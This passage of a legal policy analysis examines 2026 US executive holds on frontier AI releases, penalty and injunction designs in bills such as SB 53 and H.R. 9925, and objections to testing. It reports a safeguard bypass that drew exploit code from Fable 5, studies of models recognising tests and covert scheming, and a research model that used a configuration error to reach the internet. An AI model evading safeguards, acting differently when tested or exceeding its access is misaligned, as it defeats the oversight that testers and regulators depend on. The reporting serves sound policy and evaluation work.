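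Allowing release unless the government stops it does not work for released weights. H.R. 9925 extends an order to fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone could keep using and sharing them. The order also covers models trained on the original's outputs only if they are developed after the order, so it would not cover a copy distilled the day before.

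Congress could fix much of this without requiring prior approval of every model. It could add this sentence to the bill's transparency duties: "A frontier developer may not release the weights of a frontier model until 30 days after it has sent the Secretary its complete test results." The Secretary would then have 30 days to issue an order while the developer still had the only copies of the weights.

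## Holding back releases without a statute: the executive branch in 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by December 2026, but the federal government had already forced two frontier models off the market and delayed the launch of a third. Drafters need to know how this happened because any new clause would operate alongside the powers that officials used. They should compare the clause's benefits and drawbacks with what the government already does, rather than with a market where companies release whatever they like.

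### The order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and chose to share it with selected partners instead of the public, according to The Information. The announcement alarmed officials, and the White House began work on an executive order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

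President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

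The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue over a breach of section 3(c).

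### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

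According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had voluntarily tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the recall.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the recall removed very little danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it also reports that researchers at CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

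On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests.

Although the dispute was about one bypass of one model, the company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic accepted conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set for lifting the controls.

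### What export-control law allows

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which explains how the directive could apply to Anthropic's staff.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, often in China.

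The directive to Anthropic differed from those letters in several ways. It covered every foreign national anywhere, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The reported concern was software vulnerabilities, so Commerce would have had to tie them to weapons of mass destruction or rely on another legal power. It is also debatable whether a company exports a model by answering questions on its own servers, since the customer never receives the weights.

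A company would struggle to raise these points in court. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing, and the legal questions remain unsettled.

Bullock, whose legal analysis supports federal regulation of frontier models, argues that the recall was a problem even if the danger was real. Officials were apparently caught by surprise and used powers designed for other purposes, without giving the company due process. In the government's defence, Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had only one-off private directives to use.

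### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios reported in June that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

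On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT‑5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI's technical staff were in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The public does not know which changes the government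 asked for, or whether any of them made the model safer.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. Those attending, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration chose not to publish the framework. The June order classified the capability benchmark but not the framework, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

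The known details of the framework come from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios for another report, *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models. For safety, open models need review more than closed ones, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Excluding them also means a company could avoid the review by publishing its weights.

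On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations from left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the President to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The argument is strong for small companies building closed models, because they might not learn that they need a review until shortly before launch. It is weaker for open-source developers, who seem to be exempt.

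The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable before its release.

### The SI Force and its auditors

In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. The accord contains four commitments without dates. A new task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, oversees them under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

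The White House announced the dates for the companies' pledges on December 3. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

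None of this is a condition for releasing a model. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, release a model on January 2 and receive the first audit report in the summer. The accord could still make it easier for Congress to require audits later, because the six companies would already have auditors.

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A bill that relies on the centre's test results should therefore protect its independence, for example by letting the President remove its director only for stated causes.

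### Which releases have waited

| Model | What the government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Nothing; Anthropic limited access itself | No wait for government consent |
| Fable 5 | Export controls three days after release | Offline for 19 days, June 12 to July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | The same export controls | 14 days until the first US organisations were cleared on June 26; longer for others |
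| GPT-5.6 | Request before launch | Public launch delayed 13 days, June 26 to July 9 |

Only GPT-5.6 was clearly withheld from the public until the government consented to its release. The other two were already available to their intended users when the government acted.

It is unclear whether any later release has waited for review. Companies do not have to say when they submit a model for review or give the real reason for delaying a launch. In December, Hashim and colleagues still described approval before release as the administration's current approach, which suggests that the practice did not end in July, but there is no public list of reviews to confirm this.

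### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the President now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It says the framework is voluntary in name only, since every company saw what happened to Anthropic. It does not claim that the recall was necessarily wrong, and accepts that another administration might have done the same. It worries most about secret favouritism. An administration could name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor that the President's family had invested in.

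The administration denies that it licenses model releases. A White House official told Axios in July that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c).

The denial is legally accurate, since OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It is a much less convincing account of what happened, because OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced a competitor's best model offline with a letter that arrived on a Friday evening. After that, OpenAI would have been reckless to treat a request from the same officials as optional.

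The executive branch's practice in 2026 is best described as a stop order without a statute. Release was lawful until the government objected, but officials used the threat of an objection to get companies to ask first, and for at least one launch this worked as prior approval. Calling it a "licensing system" is still a slight overstatement, because under a licence, release is unlawful until the government agrees. A bill that only forbids mandatory licensing would therefore leave the whole practice in place.

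### What a statute would add

The table compares the two interventions with an emergency order under H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026.

| | Fable 5 controls | GPT-5.6 request | H.R. 9925 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | None | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None announced | None announced | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | Given privately, if at all | Evidence shared at a hearing; written finding for a final order |
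| Appeal | Very limited | No formal order to appeal | Hearing, then a federal court for a final order |
| Equal treatment | Named one company's models | Asked of one company | One legal test for every frontier developer |

The statute might not have been faster. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on June 12, it could have lasted until July 27. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have had until July 13 to decide, whereas Fable was actually back on July 1. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 was also far shorter than the 90 days S. 5616 would have allowed for a review. Supporters of the informal approach can fairly say it moved quickly, although OpenAI had been working with officials since before June 12, so the full review took longer than 13 days.

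The advantage of a statute is that it would have required the government to say what was wrong. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model, because every model has such bypasses. That follows only if the government's standard was that strict. The government never stated a standard, so nobody outside it could tell.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An agency could turn these criteria into a published standard. But the first criterion favours developers, because a bypass scores low on it if rival models already give attackers as much help. Under S. 5616, the baseline would have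 been a world without frontier models, so the same bypass might have counted as serious.

Whether the government treated companies equally is the hardest question to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, although OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have checked whether the difference was justified.

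H.R. 9925's procedure is exclusive only for imminent catastrophic risks, so a Secretary could still send an export-control letter by citing an ordinary national security concern. A drafter could close this gap by adding: "No federal official may use any other law to prevent or delay the general release of a frontier model in the United States because of the model's capabilities or safeguards." The words "in the United States" would preserve normal controls on exports to hostile countries.

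That sentence would not stop an official from calling a developer to ask for a delay. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure of any action to restrict a model, whatever authority the government uses, and the rule should cover requests too. It could read: "An official who asks a developer to delay or limit a release must put the request and its reasons in writing, and must publish both within 30 days, except for classified details." Under this rule, OpenAI could still have agreed to wait, but the public would have known what the government wanted changed.

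## Attaching penalties and injunctions

A drafter who makes release conditional on safety testing has to decide what happens to a developer that breaks the condition. The largest developers could easily afford most of the fines in these bills, so a clause also needs a way to keep a model off the market.

### What each remedy can do

Most of the bills combine several of these remedies:

- A fixed fine sets a sum, usually a maximum, for each violation. A company can work out the cost in advance and decide to pay it.
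- A daily fine grows until the company complies, which gives it a reason to withdraw a model it has already released.
- A fine scaled to training cost rises with the size of the project. It falls as computing gets cheaper, even if the model earns just as much.
- Damages compensate people the model has harmed. They may be far larger than any fine, but they come after the harm.
- Criminal liability can send an executive to prison, a cost that the company cannot pay on the executive's behalf.
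- An injunction can order a company to withhold or withdraw a model. A company that disobeys it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the penalty until it obeys.

Only an injunction, or a stop order from an official, directly prevents a release. The other remedies make a release more expensive. A high enough cost will deter most companies, but one that badly wants to launch first may still pay.

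### What each text provides

The table covers penalties for breaking the main safety duties.

| Text | Penalty | Who may sue | Can a court act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | State attorney general | Only against an imminent threat to public safety |
| SB 1047, final | Same percentages, but only for a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | State attorney general | Yes |
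| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | State attorney general | Yes |
| RAISE Act, current | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | Yes, at least under New York's general law on repeated illegality in business |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Not under the act itself |
| S. 5616 | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | US Attorney General | Yes |
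| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | Not stated | No express power |
| H.R. 9925, ordinary duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | Yes |
| H.R. 9925, emergency orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful breach, up to ten years in prison | US Attorney General | Yes |

Illinois's SB 315 also relies on civil penalties and has no injunction clause. California's SB 53 has the same gap, but the state's attorney general may be able to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. A breach of SB 53 probably counts as one. A drafter should not rely on that law, because a company could spend months arguing that the legislature meant the fine to be the only remedy.

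S. 2938 has the toughest fine on paper because its $1 million a day is a minimum, but its one-sentence penalty clause provides that a violator "shall be fined" without specifying whether the fine is civil or criminal. If it is criminal, prosecutors must prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. They may also have to prove to a jury how many days it lasted, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that juries must find the facts that raise a criminal fine's maximum. Adding the words "civil penalty" and naming the US Attorney General as the enforcer would settle both questions.

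H.R. 9925 is more careful, but it has a gap in its penalties for very large developers. The bill lists the subsections of section 5 whose breach leads to a fine. The list includes subsection (k), which a developer could hardly violate because it only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. It omits subsection (l), on keeping records, and subsection (n), which requires the developer to show the government its unredacted assessment reports on request. A developer that refused to hand over a report would therefore face no fine under that list. The US Attorney General could still seek an injunction, because that power covers the whole section.

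The same bill sets a much lower penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement. That amount is reasonable for missing paperwork, but the same penalty applies if the developer lies about its ownership in the statement.

### Who may sue

Nearly all these texts leave enforcement to attorneys general. New York's June 2025 text expressly ruled out private lawsuits under the act, and SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its penalty. H.R. 9925 does not mention private suits over a developer's breach, and federal courts rarely allow such suits unless Congress has clearly authorized them.

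Legislators have good reason to bar private lawsuits over a release condition, because a competitor could use one to delay a rival's launch, and a judge might have to hear dozens of cases about the same model. But if only one office can sue, nobody else can act when that office is short of staff or unwilling.

H.R. 9925 partly solves this by letting states enforce its reporting, framework and assessment duties. A state attorney general who has opted in can sue for the same penalties and injunctions that the US Attorney General can seek. The state must normally give notice first, and the US Attorney General can join the case.

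Federal suits would still take priority over state suits. If the federal government sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the court would have to pause the state's case. The pause would end if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might count as a binding decision, so the state could be unable to resume its case even if the company paid very little. A drafter could prevent this by letting a state continue its case if the federal government does not seek an injunction within 14 days.

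States could not enforce an emergency order. If the Commerce Secretary halted a model and the company ignored the order, only the US Attorney General could take the company to court.

Some proposals would also let victims sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. People could bring class actions and would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's losses. A draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn combines developer liability and a federal right to sue with a federal testing programme, set out under the same headings as S. 2938.

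The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this regime ambitious, but its reach depends on the meaning of "unintended" and "third parties." If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and the model obeys, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not, so the draft should specify whose intention counts. "Third parties" may also exclude a business customer whose own AI agent deletes company records, although the customer could probably sue under its contract. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties but gave no amounts.

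Liability for damages covers dangers that the legislature did not foresee, and it gives the company a reason to take precautions that no statute lists. Unlike a release condition, it does not require the company to wait before releasing a model, and it gives officials no power to impose a delay.

### Penalties before harm: the dispute over SB 1047

The most contested question about SB 1047's enforcement was whether California could punish a developer before anyone was hurt. Under the July 2024 text, a company that released a model without the required safety assessment could have faced a fine of 10% of its compute cost, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

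Anthropic objected that methods for preventing AI catastrophes were still new and changing quickly. If the state could sue over a safety protocol before any harm, officials with little experience of the technology would decide which precautions were good enough. Companies might then focus on satisfying those officials instead of finding better precautions. Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own methods and to face liability if a catastrophe showed they had been careless.

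The sponsors accepted part of this argument. In his overview of the August amendments, Calvin wrote that, to address concerns about "premature enforcement", the bill would now allow civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. He argued that this still protected public safety. The attorney general could have acted before anyone died, because an imminent threat was enough.

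The August amendments made fines harder to impose but injunctions easier to obtain, so some enforcement was still possible before harm occurred. Under the July text, a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition, along with the express mention of shutdown and deletion. A developer that skipped its tests could therefore have escaped a fine but still faced a court order to withdraw the model.

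Calvin described the bar for an injunction under existing California law as "high but reachable when truly necessary", because the wrongful act must threaten irreparable injury. The bar may have been lower for the attorney general. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court addressed cases where a government body seeks to stop a violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions. If the government will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer that would lose its main product might be able to show this, and the judge would then have to weigh the two harms.

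Anthropic's argument is persuasive when a company has made a serious effort and officials simply prefer another method, but much weaker when the company has not finished its own tests. Even without knowing the best way to test for biological risk, a judge can see that a company planned 200 hours of testing and stopped after 120. Other safety laws punish this kind of shortcut even when no accident results, as when a driver is fined for running a red light at an empty junction.

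Liability after a catastrophe is also limited by what the developer can pay, and Anthropic's argument does not overcome this. If a developer is worth $100 billion and its model causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of the loss, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer is likely to cover $1 trillion.

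A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for broad liability after harm. It says developers should pay for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general can prove that their safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise, it argues, they will focus on what the rules require rather than on what would make their systems safe. It also proposes consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Developers would then pay for near misses while they still had the money, which would reduce the problem of their being unable to pay for a catastrophe. The commentary answers the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by saying that developers would pay only for harm they cause.

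The state should be able to penalise a company before any harm occurs for failing to do something definite, such as completing a test or filing the results. Disputes about whether a company chose the best precautions can wait until there is harm or an imminent threat.

By October 2026, Anthropic was willing to let the government block a model before it caused harm, but only if the government proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. The second criticism would be right if the court procedure replaced the powers officials had used against Fable 5.

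### A release 30 days too early

Suppose a company spends $200 million on compute to train a model, starts safety testing, and puts the model on sale 30 days before the tests end. The model passes without having harmed anyone.

The table below assumes that:

- The release happens in February 2027, and each unenacted or superseded text is in force as written.
- The company is large enough for every duty to apply, and this is its first violation.
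- The company's published framework promises to finish these tests before any release.
- A daily fine runs for all 30 days, and a court imposes the maximum, or the minimum for S. 2938.
- The company has $20 billion in yearly revenue, or $1.64 billion in 30 days. The largest developers earn more.

| Text | Fine | Share of 30 days' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Up to $20 million | 1.2% |
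| SB 1047, final | None | 0% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Up to $10 million | 0.6% |
| RAISE Act, current | Up to $1 million | 0.06% |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million | 0.06% |
| SB 315 | None, because the framework duty begins in 2028 | 0% |
| S. 5616 | Up to $30 million | 1.8% |
| S. 2938 | Probably none | 0% |
| H.R. 9925 | Up to $30 million | 1.8% |
| H.R. 9925, in defiance of an emergency order | Up to $300 million | 18% |

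The company would earn enough to pay SB 53's maximum fine in about 26 minutes.

Under the final SB 1047, the release would have been a breach because the developer had to assess the model first. But the developer could have been fined only if there was harm or an imminent threat. If the unfinished tests had later revealed an imminent threat, the maximum fine would have been $20 million.

Under SB 53, New York's current act and H.R. 9925, a company that releases a frontier model before finishing its safety tests can be fined if it had promised to finish them first. If it made no such promise, it would not be fined as long as its transparency report was truthful.

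The company would probably owe nothing under S. 2938 for releasing the model before the tests ended, because the bill requires only participation in the Energy Department's programme. If a court decided that the early release did not count as participation, the minimum fine would be $30 million.

The last row assumes that the Commerce Secretary served an order before the release and that the order stayed in force for all 30 days. Executives who willfully directed the release could also go to prison. This is probably the only penalty in the table that would worry a company of this size.

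An injunction could do more than any of the smaller fines. If the attorney general learned of the breach on release day and got a temporary order three days later, the model would be on sale for three days instead of 30. That would still be too late for an open-weight model, because people could download copies in those three days and keep using them.

### Why a company might still release early

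Total revenue overstates what a company gains by launching early, since it would have sold its older models anyway. Suppose the new model increases sales by 5%, and half of the extra money is profit. The company then gains about $41 million from the 30 days. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would still profit from launching early in every row of the table except the last.

The company might also expect to escape the fine. In simple terms, a fine removes the profit from a violation if

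probability of paying × fine > gain

If the state has a 50% chance of finding out and winning, the fine must exceed $82 million to deter an early launch, or about $2.7 million for each of the 30 days. Bad publicity and legal costs would add to the deterrent, but an early launch might also win customers who stay for years.

A fine based on revenue keeps up with a company's growth better than a fixed sum. The European Union's AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. The €15 million figure matters for a laboratory that relies on investors' money, since 3% of $30 million in revenue is only $900,000. A fine based on training cost would also be significant for such a laboratory, and unlike a fixed sum it would grow with the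 size of the project. The law should therefore base fines on a share of revenue or a share of training cost, whichever is higher.

### Counting violations

SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" but does not say how to count violations. If a company releases a model too early and a million people use it for a month, a court could count one violation for the release (a maximum fine of $1 million), one for each of 30 days ($30 million) or one for each user ($1 trillion).

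California courts have sometimes counted violations by victim. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state's Supreme Court allowed a separate penalty for each customer an encyclopaedia seller had deceived. That approach suits lies told to individual buyers, but breaking a safety framework has no obvious individual victims, so a court would probably count the release as one violation.

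New York's current act raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a "subsequent" violation, but it is similarly unclear what counts as subsequent. If a company released a model before its tests ended and then missed the deadline for reporting an incident, the state could treat the late report as a subsequent violation. The company could answer that the higher maximum applies only after a court has penalised it once. A definition of "subsequent" should settle which reading applies.

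H.R. 9925 counts each day that a violation continues. A company could still argue that it broke its promise only once, on the day it launched the model. The government has the better argument, because the company keeps making the model available every day. But the bill could remove the doubt by stating that a wrongful deployment continues until the company withdraws the model or meets the condition.

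### Making an injunction usable

Under H.R. 9925, a federal court would have to issue an injunction enforcing an emergency order once the government showed that a company had violated the order or was about to. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm, and the company could not challenge a final order's validity in that case. This power is strong because a judge could act before the model is released.

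The bill's ordinary duties lack this wording. The US Attorney General could seek an injunction "ensuring compliance", but a court would probably apply the usual standard for a preliminary injunction, which requires showing that irreparable harm is likely. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency must meet the usual standard unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The government might fail to meet it for an early release like the one above because nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. Safety testing is required because of that uncertainty, so a release condition should copy the wording for emergency orders.

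The state also needs someone who can spot a violation in time to block the release. An attorney general's office with no technical staff may not understand a test report until weeks after the model is released. The law could require the developer to send a short notice ten days before release, listing each required test and whether it is finished. A lawyer could read the notice quickly and ask for an injunction if a test was unfinished.

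A clause that fixes most of these problems could read: "A developer that deploys a covered model before completing a test required by this Act is liable for a civil penalty for each day until it completes the test or withdraws the model. The daily maximum is 0.02% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the preceding year or 0.1% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, whichever is higher. On the attorney general's application, and without requiring proof of harm, a court shall order the developer to withhold or withdraw the model until it completes the test."

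For the company in the example, the maximum would be $4 million a day, or $120 million for the 30 days, more than the $82 million needed to remove the profit. A laboratory that had spent as much on training but had only $30 million in yearly revenue would face up to $200,000 a day, or $6 million in total. Losing a fifth of its revenue would hurt the laboratory but probably not close it.

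## Answering the objections that led legislators to cut these clauses

Stronger penalties make a release condition harder to ignore, but they also give opponents more reason to fight it. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law. In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but even that requirement was gone from the final text. Most objections to release conditions are better reasons to redraft a clause than to delete it.

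### Testing cannot show that a model is safe

Safety tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out. A model that refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.999^3000). With that failure rate, a million such requests after release would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

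That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which recent research gives reason to doubt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test session as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

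*SayDo* (2026) studied the behaviour of models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference, a test that aroused suspicion in 80% of episodes would record an unsafe rate of 27%, and a law with a 30% limit would allow the model's release even though its rate in real use would be 39%.

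But a model might suspect a test mainly when the danger is obvious, and refuse because of the danger rather than the suspicion. The study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, then did what the operator had asked.

Safety training can make safety test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. The paper argues for narrower safety claims, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

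Outsiders also find weaknesses that testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

All this is a strong argument against a law that demands proof of safety. No tester could honestly certify such proof, yet Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was considering a process to release models "after they've been proven safe".

The objection that tests can miss dangers is a much weaker argument against forbidding release when a test has found one. A model may pass by hiding an ability, but if it breaks into a network during a test, it has that ability. Li and colleagues note that a test can also overstate the danger, because a model may behave badly when it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer should therefore be able to repeat a failed test under more realistic conditions.

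Tests have already led a company to hold back a model. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

A drafter can reduce the problem of models recognizing tests by requiring evaluators to estimate how often a model does so and to read records of its ordinary use inside the company. If a model passes, the law should call it "tested" rather than "safe".

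### Waiting costs too much, or helps China

Delaying a model's release can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower development but mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a new model would help researchers find such a cure sooner, people will die while its release is on hold for approval.

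The known delays and testing periods range from days to months:

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| Safety testing of GPT-4 | Six months |
| Safety testing of o3, 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| OpenAI's pause of some training, August 2026 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause of training and evaluation for its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days |
| Government review of GPT-5.6 after its planned launch date | 13 days |
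| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | At least six weeks |
| S. 5616, limit for one review | 90 days |

The testing times for GPT-4 and o3 come from a Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relay. Axios reported the length of the August pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the later pause ran from September 20 to October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that that pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

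Anthropic probably delayed a model's training rather than its release, though accounts differ. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying the company postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also calls it a training delay, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release. Anthropic separately held back some releases while it improved its filters against misuse.

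The companies chose when to pause and for how long, so we can't infer the cost of a compulsory wait from these cases. But the pauses show that leading developers will accept delays of several weeks when they think the danger justifies it.

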